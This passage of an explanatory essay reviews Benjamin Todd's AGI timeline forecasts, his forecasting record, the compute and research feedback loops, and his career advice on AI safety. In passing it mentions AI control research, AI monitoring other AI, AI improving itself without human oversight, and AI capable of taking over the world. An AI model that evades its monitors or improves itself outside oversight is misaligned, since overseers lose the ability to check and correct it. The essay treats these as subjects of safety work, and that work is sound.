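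Such a gap does not necessarily invalidate Todd's extrapolation. If real-world horizons were 33 times shorter but doubled just as fast, they would lag by five doublings, or 20 months, which would move Todd's dates from 2028 to 2030. Naam makes a more serious claim, inferred from OpenAI's figures for June to October, that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly. Four months of data from one company is not much evidence, but it comes from the kind of work that matters most here.

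### Other people's forecasts

In *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (since updated as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*), Todd (2025) reviewed the forecasts of five groups and concluded that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion. The leaders of AI companies expect AGI in two to five years. They know the most about the next models, but also have the most to gain from hype. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans by the early 2030s, and a 50% chance by 2047. But they gave only a 20% chance that it could automate all occupations by 2079. Todd finds these estimates hard to reconcile, since occupations are bundles of tasks.

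In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave on average a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Both dates had slipped by two years over the previous year. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 when asked in 2023. The outliers are 33 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political events, who in 2022 gave only a 25% chance by 2048.

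Todd puts little weight on the superforecasters because they answered before ChatGPT came out, they knew little about AI, and their predictions about training compute have already failed. Being good at predicting next year's politics may also not help much with predicting a new technology decades ahead. One reader of the forum version complained that Todd emphasized expert opinion when it supported his case and discounted it when it didn't. Elsewhere in the thread, Todd wrote that he was critical of using the company leaders' predictions and that his argument did not rest on them.

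One of his reasons no longer applies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026, well after reasoning models had appeared. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it in 2047. The median expert said 2050. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI. AI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and a majority of the panel had to agree that it had. This definition explains part of the difference between these forecasts and Todd's, but probably not fifteen years of it.

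The same people underestimated near-term progress. Their median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were about 3.5 hours, but METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

### His record

In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and made formal forecasts, which he describes as rushed. He scored them in October 2026, along with an estimate about open maths problems.

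| Question | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with known answers) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
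| Frontier AI revenue, annualised | $225 billion by end of 2026 | About $100 billion in autumn 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | 7% chance by December 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |

On the first two questions, he predicted faster progress than most of the panel but still greatly underestimated it. His revenue forecast is the only one he thinks may turn out too high, though the result could still fall within his range. He also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

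Todd considers his time horizon forecast on track, which seems generous. METR's figure was about three hours in both May and September, so it would have to double in three months to reach six by the end of December. Part of the problem is that METR can't produce harder tasks fast enough to measure the newest models.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% is the same size of step as going from 2% to 4%, but he had expected something more like 10% to 12%. On FrontierMath, his original article's rough extrapolation of 50% to saturation for the end of 2026 was more accurate than the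 more cautious number he gave five months later.

Todd's forecasts were furthest off in maths, where many AI researchers also underestimated progress. He had expected a wider gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new idea, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of the Millennium Prize kind.

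All this is strong evidence against the view that AI would stall on hard technical problems, but much weaker evidence for AGI by 2030. Todd's clearest misses were in maths and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and people who raise the messy-work objection already accept that AI can do well in those fields. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly notes that a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is a long way off. Such a person may have to revise their forecasts very little in light of these results.

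In November, OpenAI also published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times faster. On its face, this suggests that Todd's first driver is speeding up, though he had described it as slowing only a month earlier.

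A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), gave a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which was that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of research into one model in about March 2026. On this account, the steep part of the curve may just show OpenAI catching up. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

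Broader measures of ability also show no break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tried to explain in a research note of 5 December why loss broke its trend while two such measures, ECI and MCI, did not. Its tentative answer is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next word without improving as much at month-long tasks, which require it to use millions of words well.

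## Does he expect AI progress to speed up or slow down around 2030?

Todd expects AI progress to either speed up or slow down, depending on what happens between 2028 and 2032. Companies can't keep adding computing power and researchers at today's rates for much longer. By the time they have to slow down, AI may earn enough to pay for its own expansion and be good enough at research to make up for the researchers they can't add. If so, progress continues or speeds up. If not, he expects it to slow gradually over several years, and the yearly chance of reaching AGI to drop.

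### What could slow it down

Money is the smaller problem. Companies are already building clusters that could in 2028 train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, but Todd thinks companies could afford it if AI revenue also reaches trillions.

Chips are harder to get. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones, so AI chips could grow much faster than chip production as a whole by taking a larger share. They now take about half. After one more doubling, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and the factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon and which only one company, ASML, can supply. Todd told 80,000 Hours readers that even a fully stretched ASML might add only 20% a year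 to world chip production from 2029. Chips also improve by about 30% a year, so:

1.2 (more chips) × 1.3 (better chips) = 1.56 times more compute a year

Todd rounds this to 50%. Compute is now growing about threefold a year, and at the slower rate a tripling would take about two and a half years. If progress followed compute, two years of progress at today's pace would take nearly five years, the top of Todd's range of three to five. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the same 20% rate for the growth in chipmaking machines today, in the middle of the boom, so the figure isn't a pessimistic guess about the future.

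Electricity is another limit. Even if AI chip sales hold steady, the chips will use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would bring that to 40%. Building enough power plants would take time and skilled labour, and regulators might block some of them. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the going rate. TSMC has also spent only $150 billion on new plant and equipment over five years, and its customers could fund far more if they had trillions in AI revenue. Todd therefore thinks the physical limits will probably slow growth, though possibly not for long.

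The last constraint is the supply of researchers. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so a steady rate of progress needs a growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If the number of people doing this research has to double every one to three years, companies will eventually run out of suitable recruits. Todd guesses that growth will start to slow in the early 2030s. If growth in compute and staff both slow sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

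### The algorithmic feedback loop

AI could remove the staffing limit by doing the research itself. Better algorithms would then make better AI researchers, which would find better algorithms, and so on. In his 2026 primer for 80,000 Hours, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd says this depends on whether doubling research effort, with no extra chips, would make the algorithms at least twice as good.

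If algorithm quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, which produces another doubling, until the process hits some other limit. If quality less than doubles, each round adds less than the one before and the feedback loop fades.

Todd thinks the data point to yes. In his podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the AI research workforce had grown by 30–40% a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled. Taking 35% for the workforce, the ratio of doublings is:

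log 3 ÷ log 1.35 ≈ 3.7

So efficiency doubled 3.7 times for every doubling of the workforce. Assuming 30% workforce growth gives 4.2, and assuming 40% gives 3.3. All three figures are far above the 1 needed for the loop.

But the compute available to researchers for experiments also grew rapidly over these years, and Todd writes in his October 2026 article that algorithmic progress depends on it. In his ratio, he attributes all the progress that came from the extra experiments to the researchers.

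A rough correction shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers and compute count equally, so that doubling only one of them is half a doubling of research effort, and suppose compute for experiments triples every year. In a year:

- the workforce doubles 0.43 times and compute doubles 1.58 times, so effort doubles about 1.01 times (the average)
- efficiency doubles 1.58 times, or about 1.57 times per doubling of effort
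- with chips fixed, doubling the researchers is half a doubling of effort, so efficiency doubles only about 0.8 times

That is below 1, so the loop fades. On these assumptions, researchers would have to count for at least about 58% of effort for the loop to sustain itself. Nobody knows the true share, but Wiblin infers from the documentation for Anthropic's Mythos model that Anthropic considers compute much more important. This calculation is crude, and it leaves out that better algorithms also help the loop by reducing the compute that experiments need. Even so, 3.7 puts the loop much too far above 1.

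Even a fading loop could bring a large burst of progress, because the first step is so big. Todd estimates that each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million AI researchers, when fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI today. How far the burst goes depends on when other constraints take over. The most complete model Todd has seen is by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, who estimated in 2025 that the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one, and possibly as many as ten. The number of AI models that a given stock of chips can run has grown about threefold a year, so three years' progress would turn 10 million digital workers into:

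10 million × 3³ = 270 million

They would be more capable as well as more numerous. Three years of progress is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and this time it would start from near human level. Todd doesn't expect this to happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time, but he thinks it could take only months.

### Chips and robots

Todd's primer describes two other feedback loops that could transform the economy even if the algorithmic one fails. They would take perhaps five to twenty years.

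In the chip loop, AI companies spend their revenue on chips, use the chips to run more and better AI, and earn more revenue. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a professional, it might earn $20 or $200 an hour, and investors would put trillions into making more. Chip production has been doubling roughly every year, which would turn the 270 million digital workers into 540 million a year later. Todd thinks the evidence for this loop is stronger than for the algorithmic loop. Each year, frontier companies have multiplied their compute by three to four and their revenue by four to five. Historically, each doubling of investment in chips has brought about a fivefold increase in computing power.

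That last figure comes from decades of data, though, and the lithography problem is about how much ASML and TSMC can add in a single year. Revenue growth has also cooled a little. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave an annualised growth rate of 8x for frontier revenue in 2026, but at the end of September he reported 5.5x.

Digital workers would eventually run out of useful work that doesn't need hands. Todd imagines everyone having 100 PhDs to check every tiny decision, when another chip would no longer be worth its cost. Robots would then become the most profitable thing to build. American car factories switched to making military aircraft soon after the Second World War broke out, and today's car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year. Todd thinks the same factories could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year.

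The economics of this loop are fairly standard. Doubling both the workers and the factories roughly doubles output. In today's economy a company can reinvest profits in machines but can't manufacture people, so bigger factories have fewer workers per machine and returns fall. Robots that build more robots remove this limit. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in work for Epoch AI, put a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 into a standard growth model and found that output would grow by 30% a year. At that rate the economy doubles every 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth.

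The result depends on robots being able to replace human workers. Most economists either doubt that they will or model AI as a tool that still needs a person. Todd replies that most arguments against explosive growth are arguments that such robots won't exist. I think he is right, but that means anyone who doubts they will exist can't take reassurance from the 30% figure. The number of car factories doesn't help much either, because someone still has to design a robot worth making in them.

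Epoch AI's GATE model covers the stage before full automation. It starts with AI that can do 10% of economically important tasks, and the proceeds are reinvested in hardware. With the default settings, world output doubles within five years, and after fifteen years it is 30 times larger and growing by 50% a year. This growth requires chip production to keep expanding, but it doesn't require AI to improve its own algorithms.

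### Three scenarios

In October 2026 Todd gave rough odds, on the assumption that there is no major pause in AI development:

- **Fast (40%).** AI has transformative effects within a few years. Revenue trends hold, and self-improvement works at least a bit.
- **Medium (30%).** Progress starts to slow around 2029, but companies automate coding in the early 2030s. AGI may follow a year later, or more slowly, over three to ten years.
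- **Others, including long (30%).** AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but can't do the messy, long-term work, and life stays fairly normal for decades.

He adds that these estimates can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The fast scenario could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 65%, so I wouldn't treat its ten-point lead over the others as meaningful.

In the earlier primer, Todd described a slower future as "quite likely". In it, progress perhaps slows after 2028, AI stays bad at long-term planning, and the algorithmic loop starts only sometime in the 2030s. That is close to the medium scenario, to which he now gives 30%. He also thought then that an algorithmic loop was more likely than not, but that nobody would build an automated coder in 2027. His expectations seem to have moved earlier, though "quite likely" can't be compared exactly with a percentage.

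New evidence on how much AI helps researchers probably explains some of this. In the primer he estimated that AI raised their productivity by perhaps 3–30%. By October he was citing surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported that their coding speed-up had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model the automation of AI research, estimate that the current speed-up for coders is about 2x. They calculate that it would reach 20x in 2028 if the trend continued, which would be enough to speed up AI progress overall.

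On a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area in February, Todd was shocked to hear insiders with good forecasting records give a 10% chance that AI research would be automated within the year. He also cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance by the end of 2028. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems.

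A pause would change all of these odds, and one has become less far-fetched. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan replied in December that companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, though he thinks basing limits on loss has drawbacks.

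### Ord and Erdil

Toby Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He argued in July 2026 that coding may not be what holds research back. Someone also has to decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new architectures, and AI had not shown that it could do those things. Even if AI learned to do them, the problems might get harder as fast as the researchers improved, and progress would flatten. Wiblin describes a researcher who can now do in an afternoon some things that took a year of his PhD a decade ago. Better tools made him hundreds of times faster at those tasks, but the field as a whole progressed at roughly the same pace as before.

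Ord also doubts that a superintelligence would transform the economy straight away. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate, who may be cleverer than anyone in the company but still lacks the experience to run it. Some of that experience takes calendar time, because even many copies can't live through a business cycle that hasn't happened yet. He puts the delay at six months to twenty years, depending on the job. This is a problem for Todd's argument that 270 million digital workers would transform the world. It is less of a problem for the research loop, where the work is mostly virtual and the companies already know it well.

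Ord defines transformative AI as AI that is capable of taking over the world and has at least doubled the speed of science. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred. He calls these "broad timelines" and thinks people should prepare for both early and late arrival. Todd's three scenarios have much the same purpose, but the two differ mainly in their weights. Ord puts half his probability after 2038, while Todd gives only 30% to everything other than the fast and medium scenarios. Ord's definition is also more demanding than Todd's.

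Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is an unusual critic because Todd relies on his work for the robot loop. He accepts that automation could produce explosive growth, but he doubts there will be a software explosion, in which AI improves many times over on a fixed stock of chips and data. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Todd's 40% for the fast scenario falls between them, but that scenario covers more than a software explosion, so his estimate for a software explosion alone may be closer to Erdil's.

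### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (80% of the extra 0.9), which is a large increase but well short of Davidson's three years of progress in one.

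The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important parts. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

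Wiblin had seen less reason for alarm in July. When Mythos arrived, Anthropic's index rose by six months' worth of progress in three months. It then returned to its old rate for the next two months, even though staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. He thought a one-off increase in model size could explain the jump. METR had several more months of data and far better access, so its finding should count for more, but Wiblin's explanation may still account for part of the rise.

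An experiment from July 2026 supports the opposite view. Researchers had AI agents do AI research and asked experts to review the results. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with critical parts of the research process, and a second model with different scaffolding failed in the same ways. This is roughly what Ord would expect. But the researchers call this early evidence, and OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra.

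These findings are compatible. AI can make a research team much faster by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas. But as with the engineer who spends half her time coding, the work AI can't do limits the speedup. If that work is half the total, the team can at most double its speed. METR's doubling could be the start of Todd's loop or close to this limit.

Better algorithms may also account for much of the recent speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks that more efficient use of compute, rather than more compute, has been a very large part of the acceleration. Tenobrus gives no figure, but if efficiency is now growing faster than Todd's threefold a year, his case for the loop gets stronger. In the rough correction above, a fourfold gain would bring the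 ratio from 0.8 back to about 1. But if Wiblin is right about how Anthropic ranks compute and staff, researchers count for less than half of the effort, which would lower the ratio again.

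## What does he tell people to do now?

Todd can't tell which of the three scenarios will happen, so his career advice has to work in all of them. He sets it out in *80,000 Hours*, a book he rewrote around AI and published in May 2026. Most of it is a method readers can apply to any cause, but Todd told 80,000 Hours that his top two problems are people losing control of AI systems and a small group using AI to take extreme power.

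### When to aim for

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from the same month, Todd says people planning their careers should worry less about the date of AGI and more about the years in which they could have the most impact. A person's ability to help rises with experience. Someone who has spent ten years reaching an influential government post may be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. But the leverage of AI work falls as more people join the field, so Todd puts the best year where the rising curve of ability crosses the falling curve of leverage.

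If the crossing point is taken literally, it depends on the units used to measure ability and leverage. Impact is ability multiplied by leverage, so whether to wait depends on how fast each is changing. If leverage falls by 20% a year, waiting increases impact only while ability grows by more than 25% a year (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

Here is an example with invented numbers. AI work matters for ten more years, and a year's work is worth 20% less each year. A student can do 1 unit of good a year now, or 10 after five years of training. An established professional can do 10 now, or 13 after the same training. Neither does any good while training. Their totals over the ten years are:

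| | Starts now | Trains for five years first |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| Professional | 44.6 | 14.3 |

The student more than doubles her total by training, and the professional loses two-thirds of hers. Five years of training breaks even only if it makes a person about four times as able. If leverage fell by 40% a year, training would have to make her 14 times as able, and the student, like the professional, should start work now. The comparison slightly favors training because it leaves out what she would learn on the job.

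Todd tells younger people to aim somewhat later than the shortest scenario, because a student starting college now might not have graduated by 2029. Some people argue for acting as if the shortest scenario is true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person could make more of a difference. Todd says established people can concentrate on that scenario, but he thinks both younger and established people should plan for at least five or ten years.

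He also says that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years. That is slightly optimistic, because after a year of pure study, four years of work at the higher rate produce only 4.8 years' worth of output. Breaking even over five years takes a 25% gain. Todd thinks many people can gain much more than that, for instance by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

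### Getting in

Todd says people with no background in AI can move into the field within months. He suggests they start with a crash course on the main problems and who works on them. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of her interview with him for 80,000 Hours, he recommends eleven essential readings and a course from BlueDot, which trains newcomers. He then suggests that they choose a type of role and talk to as many people in the field as they can, asking what to do in the next three months to be in the best position to get a particular job. After that, he advises applying widely, including for fellowships of three months to two years, and using any spare time on a project they can show employers. He recommends that those who get offers take the best one and reassess after a year or two.

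He admits that many of these jobs are "very competitive". People who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill anywhere that teaches it, such as a start-up or a government department. They can also help from their existing jobs, by donating, correcting misconceptions about AI or building political support.

The months in this plan are the time it takes to become a serious applicant, and Todd gives no success rate. One of the book's examples, Jess Whittlestone, took much longer. She studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, moved into AI ethics, and eventually ran the AI policy team at a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Todd tells her story to make a different point, that people often become interested in a subject after they start working on it.

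The field needs more than technical researchers, though many newcomers assume otherwise. When 80,000 Hours asked organisations it considers impactful what they were short of, many said operations staff, who manage, hire, keep accounts and find offices. Todd says the field also needs people in communications, policy and government, and he sees work for lawyers, economists and even historians. Technical research used to be short of high-level ideas, but is now short of engineers who can build things like systems in which one AI monitors another.

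Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, says in a reply collected in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies* that many applicants with excellent credentials fail because they lack the particular skills or background knowledge a role requires. An organisation may also have too few managers to take on more people, as Open Philanthropy's recruiter had said of his own employer. If so, one good operations manager could make room for several researchers who are now turned away, and additional junior applicants won't help much until someone can supervise them.

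Todd also wants people to build support for a strategic pause. If AI starts to speed up its own development, companies will by default let it run as fast as it can, and he thinks that stopping for even a year or two would be very helpful. He doubts that all the companies would stop voluntarily. China would have to be part of any deal, and governments would need to set up a way to track large amounts of computing power in advance. He thinks a pause is very unlikely under the current US administration, so for now this work is preparation.

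Todd expects China to be interested in a deal to pause because it is behind. But a country that is behind gains even more if it secretly continues while the leader stops, so the deal depends on reliable tracking. He doesn't want everyone to rely on a pause, since that would leave too few people preparing for a world without one.

### Skills that gain value

Todd thinks 10% unemployment is quite likely, partly because AI is improving so quickly. Suppose AI can do 0.5% of a job and that share grows eightfold a year. It can do 4% the next year, 32% the year after, and all of it the year after that, so employment figures from the early years would give little warning.

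But automating part of a job can increase demand for the people who do it. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of the new guide, uses the example of bank clerks. After cash machines arrived in the United States, the number of clerks per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened enough new ones that total clerk employment rose for two decades. Then customers moved to online banking and employment fell.

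Radiologists may still be in the rising phase. US employment grew from 29,530 in May 2021 to 31,960 in May 2023, despite predictions that AI would soon replace them. A study of 14 radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. If AI doubled the speed of that part alone, their output would be:

1 ÷ (0.636 + 0.182) ≈ 1.22 times what it was

That fits Todd's estimate of a 20–30% gain. Even if reading images took no time, output would rise by only 57%. The study is from 2013 and covers one city, so the share of time spent reading images may be different elsewhere.

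Todd looks for four things in a skill:

- It is hard to automate. Long, messy projects and physical work in unpredictable places should hold out longest.
- It complements AI. Engineers who review code become more useful as AI agents write more of it. A Neapolitan tailor may be hard to automate, but better AI doesn't make his skill any more useful.
- People would use far more of what it produces. Nobody files extra tax returns because accountants get cheaper, but many people would take more holidays if they cost a tenth as much.
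- It takes other people a long time to learn. Waiting tables at a good restaurant may survive automation, but workers from other jobs can move into it quickly, which limits how fast wages rise.

The guide recommends skills that are valuable today and have at least two of these features. Todd's example of the last feature is electricians in Virginia, where companies are building many data centres and electricians' wages are 37% above the national average. That figure compares Virginia with the whole country, so we can't tell from it how much the data centres raised electricians' pay.

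He would steer a student who could go into consulting towards office work that relies on management or social skills, rather than towards plumbing, because the gap in pay is still large. With invented figures, an office job that starts at £60,000 and loses 2% a year would pay more for almost 11 years than a trade that starts at £35,000 and gains 3% a year. For someone already torn between college and a trade, he thinks AI strengthens the case for the trade.

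Todd argued in June 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, that average wages will rise before they fall. Whether they ever fall may depend on whether AI can do the last few tasks. In one run of Epoch AI's GATE model, AI can do every economically important task by the early 2030s, and wages rise tenfold until about 2037 and then crash to zero. But if 1% of tasks always need a person, wages keep rising indefinitely, because everything else becomes cheap and production can't grow without the human part, so people can charge more and more for doing it. Todd compares this to farming, which once employed almost everyone and now employs a couple of percent of people in rich countries.

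The comparison works only if AI can't take over the last 1%. Todd's suggested examples are oversight, art and childcare, where customers may insist on a person. But as human labour gets more expensive, customers have more reason to accept a machine. Companies that remove their human overseers could also outcompete those that keep them. Todd calls the 99% scenario "very controversial" and says he doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

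### Money and personal plans

In December 2024 Todd published an essay on how an ordinary person can prepare for AGI, and he discussed the advice in the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025). He says people should prepare for the cases where their choices make a difference, though he accepts the objection that preparing might be pointless because AI will either kill everyone or make everyone rich.

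His main financial advice is to save. Someone who spends 20% more for five years might get an extra holiday each year but have a smaller pension if AGI doesn't arrive. If it does arrive, companies will need enormous amounts of capital to build chips and robots. Todd thinks savings could then grow a hundredfold, just as wages come under pressure. Savings might also buy things that nobody can buy now, such as extra years of healthy life. All of this is speculative. He also expects governments to keep redistributing some of the wealth, because voters would demand it.

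He also cites Merton's portfolio problem, a standard model of saving and spending. He says that even a sizeable chance that money stops being useful justifies spending only 1% or 2% more. In the simplest version of the model, that is a percentage of total wealth, not of current spending. A yearly chance *h* that money becomes useless raises annual spending by *h* ÷ γ of wealth, where γ measures aversion to risk. If *h* is 5% and γ is 3, spending rises by 1.7% of wealth. Someone who would otherwise have spent 4% of her wealth a year should now spend 5.7%, which is over 40% more. The case for saving therefore rests more on what money might buy after AGI than on this model.

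Todd also suggests getting citizenship in a country that will have a lot of AI wealth to share. He isn't moving to the United States himself, and says he may regret it. He guesses that qualifying for citizenship there takes five to seven years, which could be too slow in his shortest scenario. He recommends delaying anything that AI will soon do much better. He finds waiting tempting for people who would be equally happy to start a family now or in five years, though he knows this is controversial. He also recommends getting to know people who follow AI closely, keeping up with friends and exercise, and checking a few good sources in batches instead of scrolling all day.

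### Should people work at frontier labs?

Todd says that whether to work at an AI lab is a complicated question. He considers the labs some of the best places for technical safety research, and their staff can put the results into products. But good work also happens elsewhere. Redwood Research, an independent group, helped pioneer AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are trying to cause harm. The main argument against joining a lab is that it may speed up AI and bring the risks closer. For this reason, Todd's guide tells people who learn machine learning to apply it to safety or to important social problems.

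He thinks much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think catastrophe is. Someone who expects alignment research to fail will see a long pause as the only hope, and working at a lab doesn't help achieve one. Someone who thinks AI is coming anyway and that humanity will probably get through has more reason to join a lab and improve the odds.

Todd also warns people to question their motives, because it would be very convenient if the most impactful job were at a famous company that pays extremely well. He suggests judging a company by its specific decisions, such as whether it kept its commitments when doing so hurt the company. He also recommends writing down in advance what would make you reconsider, and having friends who will hold you to it. Few people can stay somewhere whose mission they reject, and he notes that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about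 safety has left.

80,000 Hours separately reached a similar position. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) wrote *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* as a revision of a 2023 article because events over the following year had made them more concerned about these jobs. Whether to take one depends on the role, the company and the person. 80,000 Hours says some roles could greatly reduce the risks, but others could do substantial harm and people should probably avoid them.

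A forum post, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, gives a simpler answer, which is always no. It argues that the labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that none of them is on course to make superhuman AI safe. If the claim about safety is right, this is a strong argument against jobs that make models more capable. It is a weaker argument against safety jobs. Todd accepts that safety research sometimes makes AI more capable too, but he thinks a fast-moving industry without it would be worse.

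In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) that OpenAI had been so manipulative and reckless that effective altruist groups should stop giving it free resources. He wanted Anthropic removed too, but thought that case was less clear. The board's manager agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. By then the board listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety roles, and he kept these because a listing was not meant as an endorsement.

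Critics replied that a listing looks like an endorsement whatever the board intends. One defender pointed out that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better if the person hired cared about safety. This old replaceability argument is reasonable for a safety role, but it doesn't address the critics' worry about what readers would infer from seeing OpenAI on a list they trust. A warning beside each job would have eased much of that worry.

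### The turn to AGI

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to focus on AGI, three years after Todd stopped running it, though the decision matches his own priorities. It now chooses roles for its job board to suit people who expect transformative AI in the coming years, and Barnes tells undecided people that other boards offer more variety. 80,000 Hours still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems in September 2026.

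If AGI arrives by 2030, careers advice on other subjects may come too late to matter much, which is a good reason for the organisation to focus on AGI. But this focus leaves less advice for people who care most about poverty or animals, and it gives up some of the freedom to switch causes that Todd valued in 2015. His book is broader than the organisation's new focus.

Todd thinks AI may now be the best way to help the global poor as well. He would like the major powers to agree not to race, in exchange for sharing the benefits with everyone. He recognises that this won't persuade many people in global health. They often chose the field because they wanted something grounded in evidence, and that preference makes them reluctant to bet on AGI.

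### Has the advice changed who works on AI safety?

SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* says 80,000 Hours has led thousands of people to change careers, including some who helped launch the field of AI safety. That claim comes from publicity for an interview, which doesn't explain how the figure was reached. Todd estimates that only 1,000 or 2,000 people work full-time on the risk of losing control of AI, so many of those who changed careers must be doing something else.

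For several years 80,000 Hours tried to measure its effect by counting "plan changes", cases where people said it had led them to change their career plans. Staff weighted each change by how much good they expected it to do, so one very promising case could count for as much as dozens of small ones. 80,000 Hours later switched to estimating how many years of a person's best work it had gained. Both measures rely on guesses about what people will achieve and what they would have done otherwise.

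Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people say the advice brought them into AI safety, and each works there for ten years. At face value, the advice added 1,000 years of work. If 60 of them would have joined a year later anyway and the other 40 never would have, it added only 460 years (40 × 10 + 60 × 1). Some also took jobs that a good runner-up would have filled. Many had also read the same books, talked to friends in the field and done a fellowship, each of which could be credited with the same 460 years.

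People also disagree about which career moves count as successes. Todd would probably count a safety researcher joining OpenAI in 2016 as a gain, while someone who tells every engineer to stay away from the labs might count it as a loss.
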